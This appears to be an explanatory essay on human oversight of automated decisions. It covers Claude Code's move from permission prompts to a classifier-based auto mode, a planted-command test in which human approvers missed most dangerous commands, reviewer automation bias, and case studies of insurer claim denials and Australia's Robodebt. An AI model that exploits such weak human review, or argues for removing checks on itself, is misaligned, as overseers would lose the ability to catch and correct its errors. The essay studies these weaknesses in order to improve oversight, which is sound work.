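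### Programmers and their agents

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, writes, runs and changes software for its user. Until August 2026 it asked by default for permission before each action, which kept a human in the loop. Users could also let it approve its own actions while they watched, which put them on the loop.

People made that switch as they gained experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

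Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a change of method. New users check each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean more errors caught. When Anthropic classified the reasons for interrupting, only 32 per cent were to correct the agent or give it missing information. In another 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users already had what they needed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in concluding that people can safely let the agent act with fewer approvals.

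Data collected outside Anthropic support part of its account. In *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real sessions with coding agents, users were far from passive: they interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns and objected to its response after roughly 46 per cent of prompts. But the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted, and had presented these questions as an important form of oversight.

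Asking people to approve every action proved a very weak safeguard in a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent once testers had seen 50 or more requests. "Auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

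People refused only six of the dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Putting a person behind the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, and 110 would still have got through.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they might have looked harder if their own files had been at risk. Ordinary users don't seem to look very hard either, since they approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most of the requests are surely harmless, but the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work.

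Since 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions have run in auto mode by default. Users have given up control over single actions, though few of them were exercising it. The figure for the AI's plans suggests that they kept control where they could use it. A plan describes in ordinary language what the AI is about to do, so a person can compare it with what they wanted. That is harder with the two-hundredth permission request of the day, which shows a line of code and interrupts other work. For programmers, the change looks more like a shift to a different kind of control than a loss of it.

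The same change could be a real loss elsewhere. Interrupting works only if someone is watching and the damage is reversible. By January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns lasted over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Programmers can at least test the finished code and can usually restore an earlier version, but a welfare officer has no similar way to test a decision to stop somebody's benefits. Anthropic concedes that the shift may be slower, or take another form, where checking the work needs as much expertise as doing it. The company still advises lawmakers against requiring a person to approve every action, which is sound advice judging by the evidence from its own testers.

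Auto mode also moves the decision about what is too dangerous from the user to a classifier that Anthropic designed, within rules that the user's organisation can add to. Most users are probably safer for it, but it is also the sort of step that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where a sensible change backed by good evidence takes a decision away from a person.

### Why better AI weakens the case for review

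The value of human review depends on the quality of the AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer catches 80 per cent of an AI system's errors, a far higher share than Anthropic's testers caught, and wrongly overrides 10 per cent of its correct decisions. The more accurate the system is, the fewer errors the reviewer can catch and the more correct decisions the reviewer will override.

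| AI error rate | Errors without review | AI errors the reviewer misses | Correct decisions the reviewer spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 990 | 1,010 |

Review removes 800 errors from the worst system's decisions. The same reviewer, working equally hard, makes the best system's results ten times worse, because there are only 100 errors to find and 9,900 correct decisions that the reviewer can wrongly change.

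If a reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct decisions, review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*). In this example the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 per cent. For review to reduce errors in the system with a 1 per cent error rate, a reviewer who still caught 80 per cent of errors could wrongly override no more than about one in 124 correct decisions.

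As the software improved, real reviewers would trust it more and override it less, so they would overturn fewer correct decisions but also catch fewer errors. At the extreme, they would be paid to approve everything, and all 100 errors would remain. In the example, this nominal review leaves 910 fewer errors than conscientious review.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts, detecting deception and spotting unsafe plans. The study compared the most common answer among three people with that of Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The human answer was right 62.5 per cent of the time and Sonnet's 65.3 per cent. Only the human answer was right on 12.7 per cent of items, and only Sonnet's on 15.5 per cent. Using the human answer whenever the two disagreed would therefore have given slightly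 worse results than using Sonnet's alone, even though Sonnet was wrong about a third of the time.

When people could see three possible answers from the model, each with a short rationale, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 per cent. But their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on the items the model got wrong and rose on the items it got right, so their pattern of right and wrong answers became more like the model's. The researchers didn't design the comparison to prove cause and effect, but a second kind of assistance produced much the same pattern. An employer who tracked only the reviewers' average score would have seen almost no change, although the reviewers had lost much of their value as a check on the model.

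### Reasons to keep a reviewer anyway

Reviewing only the doubtful cases can reduce errors. Suppose the 1 per cent system flags 500 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and 80 of its 100 errors are among them. The reviewer corrects 64 errors but makes 42 correct decisions wrong, which leaves 78 errors instead of 100. Review helps here because 16 per cent of the flagged cases are wrong, which is above the break-even rate of 11 per cent. If only 40 of the errors had been among the flagged cases, review would have raised the total to 114.

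Selective review is a good idea, but it depends on whether the system can identify when it is likely to be wrong, and there is still no dependable way to do this. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human answers. A perfect judge that always picked the right answer when either Sonnet or the people had it would have reached 78.0 per cent accuracy. On average, the automatic methods they tested did no better than relying entirely on the people or the model, whichever was more accurate.

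A second reply is that some errors do more harm than others. In the 1 per cent example, review prevents 80 errors and creates 990, so it is still worthwhile if an AI error does more than about twelve times the harm of a wrong override. That is plausible where the AI might delete a hospital's records and a wrong override takes up ten minutes of a nurse's time. In lending or welfare, the two mistakes often do equal harm, because wrongly refusing an applicant does the same damage whether a reviewer or software does it.

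Errors can also be correlated. Different clerks make different mistakes, but a fault in one AI system can affect everyone with the same unusual circumstances, perhaps at every agency that bought the software. An average error rate of 1 per cent may conceal a group for whom nearly every decision is wrong. People tend to fail on different cases from AI. In the data that Shi and colleagues collected, human errors overlapped less with either model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other. That gives an institution a reason to prefer a human check over a second AI, provided that the person forms a view before seeing the AI's. Someone who examines a random sample and can halt the system when a pattern of errors appears would catch a correlated fault without having to overrule individual decisions and risk reversing correct ones.

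The remaining reasons for review have little to do with accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight to fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy as well as freedom from bias. Someone refused a benefit may want to explain circumstances that the form didn't cover, and to hear reasons from an official who is accountable for them. Software that is right 99 times in 100 doesn't meet that need, which may be the only one that matters to the person whose case it gets wrong. A right to contest decisions meets this need better than routine approval of every file, because the reviewer hears from someone who has a reason to think the decision was wrong.

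An institution may also want to keep the ability to return to human decisions, and Moon and Boudreaux suggest that it regularly assess this ability. Keeping people in practice costs money but need not make decisions less accurate. Staff at a welfare agency could decide a few hundred cases a month without seeing the AI's answers, and the agency could compare the two sets of decisions before any took effect. That would maintain the staff's skills and measure how often the staff and the AI were each wrong, which the agency needs to know to tell whether its reviewers help.

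### Green's survey and the alternative

Ben Green of the University of Michigan described much of this problem before the present generation of AI. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised that officials could still disagree with the software. Seven required "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

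Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges did overrule software that estimates a defendant's risk, but often to detain people it had recommended for release. They were also frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of their algorithm's errors, but Green regarded such results as exceptions.

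Green argues that the policies also did harm by making doubtful software acceptable. Wisconsin's highest court acknowledged that a risk score was imperfect but allowed judges to use it in sentencing, on the understanding that they would use their discretion. The score's developer likewise told staff to override it where appropriate. With a person nominally in charge, an agency can adopt a poor system, and the vendor and the managers can blame the judge or clerk when it fails.

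Green proposes to replace this with institutional oversight. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it must explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on human reviewers, it must show evidence that they are effective and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency must then publish its explanation and evidence, and may not start using the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved the plan.

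Agencies could produce the evidence fairly cheaply. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists evidence that would show human approval is a real check: how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice serious errors planted by a tester, with the resulting actions blocked to prevent harm. Anthropic tested its permission requests in much the same way. If an agency's staff caught only 13.6 per cent of planted errors, it could hardly keep describing their review as a safeguard.

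Planted errors, however, work best where everybody agrees on the right answer. A tester can plant a wrong date of birth in a benefits file. It's much harder to plant a wrong judgement about whether a child is at risk, or an unfair shortlist, because people may disagree about which outcome is unbiased, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out. An agency could pass the test on clerical mistakes and still know very little about how its reviewers handle the most important decisions.

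The evidence would also go out of date. Vendors now replace their models several times a year, and each replacement changes both the errors and how reviewers respond to them. A public vote on every update is unrealistic, but a single vote at the start would soon apply to a system that has been replaced. The agency might sensibly compromise by repeating the planted-error test after each update and seeking approval again if the results fall below what it promised.

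Public approval also has weaknesses. Few residents will read a technical justification, and the agency that wants the system writes it, so someone independent would have to check the figures. But Green's procedure has the advantage of requiring a decision before the agency has dismissed its experienced staff, when refusing the system is still easy. It also holds the people who chose the system responsible, rather than the clerk who failed to stop it.

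As AI becomes more capable, agencies can supply Green's evidence more easily, which creates a deeper problem. An agency whose software is wrong 1 per cent of the time can truthfully show that its reviewers make results worse, and ask for permission to remove them. Other agencies can do the same. Each request could deserve approval on its merits, and the public could gradually consent to a government that can no longer work without AI. To prevent this, whoever approves the requests would have to consider more than the individual system. They could require the agency to prove that it can still make the decisions itself, for instance with results from staff who regularly decide cases unaided, and refuse permission if it can't.

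Green designed the procedure for public agencies, which can accept its delays more easily than companies can. A welfare office that waits for a council to vote doesn't lose claimants to a faster competitor.

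## Doctors' sign-off on automated insurance denials

American health insurers have competitors, and refusing a claim saves them money. Many states therefore require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. But the insurer employs that doctor and decides how long the review takes, so it can also save money by making the review quick.

An insurer may review a treatment in advance, which is called prior authorisation, or after the bill arrives. In the traditional process, staff enter the claim, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, makes the decision. Former executives told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that refusing a claim this way can cost a few hundred dollars. It was often cheaper to pay small bills without reviewing them.

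Software makes it cheaper for insurers to refuse claims. It can compare the diagnosis on a bill with a list of accepted tests, predict how many days of care a patient will need, or check medical records against coverage rules. A doctor may still have to sign the refusal, but the software has already done most of the costly work.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, used a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for refusal, and a medical director signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty refusals took about ten seconds.

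Internal documents show that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 70 doctors over those two months. One medical director signed 121,000 of the denials in January and February. Reviewing each of those for five minutes would have taken about 10,000 hours, but the two months have only 1,416 hours in total.

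Cigna's estimates for one test suggest why the review had to be so short. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than the few hundred dollars that a traditional review could cost. Having a nurse and a doctor examine each claim properly would probably have cost Cigna more than it saved by refusing them.

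Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings with the correct diagnosis codes, and denied that it lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment. That point is fair, but the patient can still end up with the bill. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the figures. Nobody outside the company knows how many claims the system approved, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate from the 300,000 refusals.

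The refusals may also have been mostly correct. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said that it was meant to stop unnecessary or even harmful care, and that everyone gains when health care costs less. But doctors who saw no files couldn't have noticed if the list was unsound, so their review was nominal whether or not the refusals were correct.

PXDX is more than a decade old and works from a simple list, so the case is weak evidence about people's tendency to trust clever machines. Cigna's doctors had nothing to examine and received a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared, so teaching them about automation bias, as the AI Act encourages, would have made no difference.

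Cigna members sued the company in July 2023, alleging that it had violated California's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists the case among the main lawsuits to follow that year.

### The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care an individual patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors' decisions to cut off coverage.

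UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said that the tool is a guide for families and caregivers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. However, InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of less than five hours, which would leave staff little room to depart from the projection even if the company calls it a guide.

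In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the breach-of-contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Since these claims depend on what the insurer promised, a company that described its process more vaguely might not face them.

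The lawsuit has already given outsiders access that no regulator's report had provided. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended how long care should last, going back to November 2017, and the records of its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to produce the source code, the data or the underlying medical guidelines. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. A stricter policy could have caused that increase with or without the software, so the records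 on staff targets may be the more important evidence.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began.

### What California and other states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

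California already allowed only licensed professionals to refuse coverage on medical grounds, so the law's more useful addition is its list of what they must consider. That list includes the patient's history, so a doctor who signs fifty refusals without opening a file doesn't meet the requirement. The law also covers reviews after treatment, which is when PXDX operated.

Software may still approve claims by itself. Requiring a doctor's review only for denials is sensible, because that is where the insurer has a financial incentive to err. The rule also gives the insurer a reason to approve borderline claims, but only if reviewing a denial takes the doctor more than a moment.

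The law sets a maximum time for a review, usually five business days, or 72 hours when the patient's health is in serious danger. It doesn't set a minimum time, limit how many denials a doctor may sign, or forbid insurers from rewarding doctors for speed.

The Department of Managed Health Care checks compliance during its periodic on-site surveys of health plans and can fine a plan for each failure, while the state's insurance commissioner supervises other health insurers. A health plan that wilfully breaks the law also commits a crime. Inspectors may examine the software. Some of the duties they enforce are very broad, including one that the software must not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to a patient. An inspector could more easily enforce a rule that insurers must record how long each review took.

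Other states have tried different wording. Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025, requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and to use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from another source. Texas's Senate Bill 815, from the same year, forbids automated systems from making adverse decisions "wholly or partly" and lets the insurance commissioner inspect such systems at any time. Arizona's word "individually" is probably the most practical of these additions, because fifty denials signed with the same time stamp would break the rule. Texas's "partly" sounds stricter but is harder to apply, because if a doctor reads the software's recommendation and agrees with it, people could dispute whether the software partly made the decision.

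### Medicare's WISeR pilot

While states were restricting automated refusals, the federal government began paying companies to screen treatments with AI. Doctors in traditional Medicare had rarely needed approval in advance. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced advance approval for selected treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. It is due to run until the end of 2031.

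A private contractor handles each state. Doctors can request approval before treatment, or treat the patient and have the contractor review the bill before Medicare pays. The contractor's software may help assess any request, but CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to do a medical review and confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria before the contractor refuses it on those grounds. The guide calls for a decision within three days and, like the Californian law, sets no minimum time for the clinician's review.

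The contractor earns money from refusals and nothing from approvals. For each refusal that stands, CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends when a patient receives the treatment, reduces it by the share of such claims Medicare refused before the pilot, and pays the contractor 25 per cent of the rest. If the average is $2,000 and Medicare used to refuse 5 per cent, the contractor earns 25 per cent of $1,900, or $475. A contractor with the worst quality score loses a tenth of its payment and still receives $427.50.

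The contractor loses the $475 if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and succeeds, or wins an appeal. If nobody challenges a wrong refusal, the contractor earns as much as it would for a correct one. Even if patients and doctors got half of a contractor's wrong refusals overturned, the contractor would still earn an average of $237.50 per wrong refusal, before the cost of handling the challenges.

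CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the design discourages improper refusals. Contractors receive only one payment per patient for a given treatment, however often the doctor resubmits, and must cover the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a contractor. These safeguards offer some protection, especially the unlimited resubmissions, which could make it unprofitable to refuse a determined doctor's request. But CMS could have avoided the problem by paying for each review regardless of the outcome. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* points out that Medicare's regular claims contractors are already reimbursed for the cost of their reviews.

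The clinician who confirms a refusal works for the company that profits from it. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contractors. Requiring a human reviewer doesn't change that, because the rule lets the contractor choose the reviewer.

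The programme's early months went badly. EFF, a digital-rights group, sued for its records and released about 1,000 pages in September 2026. Two contractors had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, had warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which is safer than refusing requests automatically.

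CMS did notice many of the problems. Hanson describes letters from the first three months in which the agency confronted four of the six contractors over backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable refusals. It told Virtix that the contractor's "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The letters don't show how many patients went without needed treatment.

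The best evidence on treatment comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared health records from the six pilot states with trends elsewhere. In the pilot's first six months, patients received steroid injections 15 per cent less often than expected and the other targeted treatments nearly 20 per cent less often (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months. The records weren't limited to Medicare patients (Levin-Scherz, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026), so the fall among patients covered by the pilot may have been larger.

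Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The figures also don't separate treatments that a contractor refused from those that doctors stopped requesting because of the paperwork, in which case there is no refusal to review.

The pilot's future is uncertain. The Senate voted 46 to 50 in July against taking up a resolution to end it, and the temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026. A House committee had earlier approved a bill that would cut off the pilot's funding.

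### Which signs an outsider can check

The clearest sign that doctors are reviewing claims in name only is a high number of refusals per doctor. Regulators can tell without seeing the software that one person can't properly examine 121,000 claims in two months. They need the number of refusals each doctor signed and the hours the doctor worked. Insurers already count refusals by doctor, as Cigna's scorecards show, and could hardly inflate the hours without paying for them.

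In California, people without a regulator's powers could find out part of this. An insurer that refuses a request there must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A group of hospitals could pool their letters and count how often each name appears. They would see only their own patients' refusals, but if one name appeared on thousands of letters a week, the regulator would have a good reason to ask for the rest.

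The time a doctor spends on each case is a useful measure, but it is easier to fake, as are the time stamps on a bank's loan refusals. Measuring it also requires access to the insurer's logs. The public knows about the 1.2 seconds per case only because reporters obtained internal documents.

A doctor's pay is easier to verify than the attention they give each case, because companies write down their targets and bonuses. CMS has published the payment formula for WISeR's contractors, so anyone can work out how much a contractor earns from a refusal. The formula doesn't cover what contractors pay their clinicians, and a clinician on a flat salary may still have a quota. In the UnitedHealth case, getting comparable records took a court order more than two years into the lawsuit. A law could require insurers to file such records with the regulator.

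An outsider can't verify whether a doctor "considered" a patient's history or exercised "independent" judgement, because a log can show at most that the doctor opened the file. California's rule that software must not "supplant" a provider's decisions has the same weakness. Such wording may still help a court punish an extreme case once somebody has found one by counting doctors' sign-offs.

More capable AI will make some of these signs less informative. Cigna's refusal letters were so vague that one patient, himself a doctor, suspected nobody had read his file. A language model can write each patient a specific explanation with details from the medical record, and a doctor can sign it just as fast. The model can also summarise a long file in a few lines, so a one-minute review might be careful or careless. The number of refusals per doctor would still reveal the most extreme cases, but the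 regulator would have to decide how much time a doctor needs with a good summary.

### Why reversal rates mislead

Reversals on appeal seem to be only a limited test of whether the first decisions were right, because very few patients appeal. Rogin, a PBS News correspondent, cites federal data showing that patients appealed about 0.2 per cent of more than 49 million denials in 2021. Cigna expected 5 per cent of people to appeal after a PXDX refusal.

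ProPublica reported that a member of Congress later wrote to Cigna, citing data on prior authorisations in which about 80 per cent of denials were overturned. She suggested that if PXDX refusals were similar, members were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. If patients appealed 5 per cent of 300,000 refusals and won 80 per cent of those appeals, there would be 15,000 appeals and 12,000 reversals. That reversal rate is consistent with Cigna being wrong in 4 per cent of all cases, if everyone who didn't appeal had a bad claim, or in 80 per cent (240,000 cases), if their claims were as good as those of the people who appealed.

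People with strong claims are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate overstate the share of all denials that are wrong. An appeal may also succeed because the patient's doctor sends documents that the first reviewer never had. On the other hand, many people with good claims don't appeal because they are ill, don't know their rights, or decide that a few hundred dollars isn't worth the trouble. Nick van Terheyden, the patient who distrusted Cigna's letter, was appealing over a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the test had just found one. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

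The best-known figure about nH Predict has the same problem. In September 2026, widely shared posts described the tool as an AI with a 90 per cent error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explained that the story was almost three years old. The figure comes from the patients' allegation about how often challenged denials are reversed, not from a measurement of all the tool's predictions.

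A low reversal rate would be no more reassuring, particularly where the insurer's own doctors decide the appeals. A WISeR contractor normally loses its payment for a refusal only after a successful challenge, so this deterrent is weakest for patients whose doctors have the least time to challenge refusals.

Regulators could estimate an insurer's error rate much better by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give the rate to within about five percentage points. At half an hour per file, the review would take 200 hours, twice what Cigna's doctors spent on all 300,000 refusals. CMS's audits of WISeR could serve this purpose if CMS drew the cases at random and published the results for each contractor.

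AI could also make appeals much easier for patients by drafting the letter and finding the relevant passages in the medical record. If Cigna's members had appealed half of the refusals instead of 5 per cent, the company would have had to examine 150,000 files, and many of the refusals would no longer have saved it money. Insurers can also use AI to answer appeals, so the advantage may not last unless an independent doctor decides them.

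## Australia's automated welfare debts

Under the scheme most Australians know as Robodebt, the country's welfare department replaced the officers who decided whether a benefit recipient owed money with software that calculated the debt and demanded it. The department tested the scheme in 2015, launched it fully in September 2016, and stopped relying on its central method in November 2019.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

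### How averaging created debts

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), while employers reported total earnings to the tax office, often for the whole year.

DHS had compared the two sets of figures for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide pay details. Under the new scheme, DHS planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. Software would instead prompt each person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply,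 couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software would spread that figure evenly across the fortnights and calculate a debt.

In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight to someone with no income, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. Then her job ends. She correctly reports no income for the year's other 13 fortnights and receives A$6,500. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. The software divides this by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. On that income, each payment should have been A$100, so she appears to owe 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, when she actually owes nothing. A 10 per cent penalty, which DHS added to many debts, brings the supposed debt to A$5,720.

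Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the period the employer reports. But employers only had to name the financial year, and people who move on and off benefits often have irregular incomes. DHS had good evidence of the problem before ministers approved the scheme. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a DHS analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amounts. Some of the differences may have been small, but a method that is wrong this often needs somebody to check it.

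DHS left the checking to the recipients. They had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. DHS deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters and told its officers to send people back to the website. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact.

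Replying could leave a person owing just as much. Anyone who logged on and confirmed that the annual total was correct, as it often was, unknowingly allowed the software to average it. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

The central calculation was a single division, so none of this involved AI in the modern sense. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the software at any time, so the government had not lost control of it. The recipients did lose control, as did the officers who had once decided whether a debt existed. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's view that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

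The change in who bears the burden of mistakes carries over to AI. As at Cigna, software meant that weak cases cost almost nothing to pursue, but here the recipients also had to find the errors. DHS went from a trial whose last part covered about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, without properly evaluating the earlier versions. A modern AI system could read payslips and would probably make fewer mistakes, but an agency could still send the demand first and check it only if somebody objects.

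### Five years of objections

The first objection came in late 2014 from lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare law. They warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. On 20 February 2015, Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed a ministerial briefing which acknowledged that the law would need to change. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee on 25 March no longer mentioned averaging and said officials would assess income the same way as before. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

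By December 2016, newspapers had reported on many people with demonstrably false debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the responsible minister that month and explained the error in averaging. One report described a young man's suicide. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, but ministers defended it for almost three more years.

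Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2017, several of its members cancelled debts on the grounds that an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. DHS complied with each ruling but kept averaging other recipients' income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's upper tier, though it could have. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the cases public, whereas the tribunal didn't publish its first-tier decisions. The official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted never having read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

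The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also investigated the scheme in early 2017 and asked whether it was legal. DSS provided a new internal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, but did not provide the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed it over and falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the process to address the concerns. The Ombudsman's report in April criticised many technical faults but concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers later cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. The Ombudsman raised the question of legality again in 2018, but DHS persuaded the office not to mention it in a follow-up report in 2019.

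In 2017, a Senate committee recommended that the government put the scheme on hold, but the government kept it running. The following year, another tribunal ruling and a critical article by a former tribunal member, Professor Carney, led DSS to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In draft advice in August 2018, the firm said the law didn't permit averaging. DSS never had the draft finalised and never acted on it.

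Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers told DHS in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the debt. DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. But it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data. Shortly afterwards it settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that such data alone could not establish a debt.

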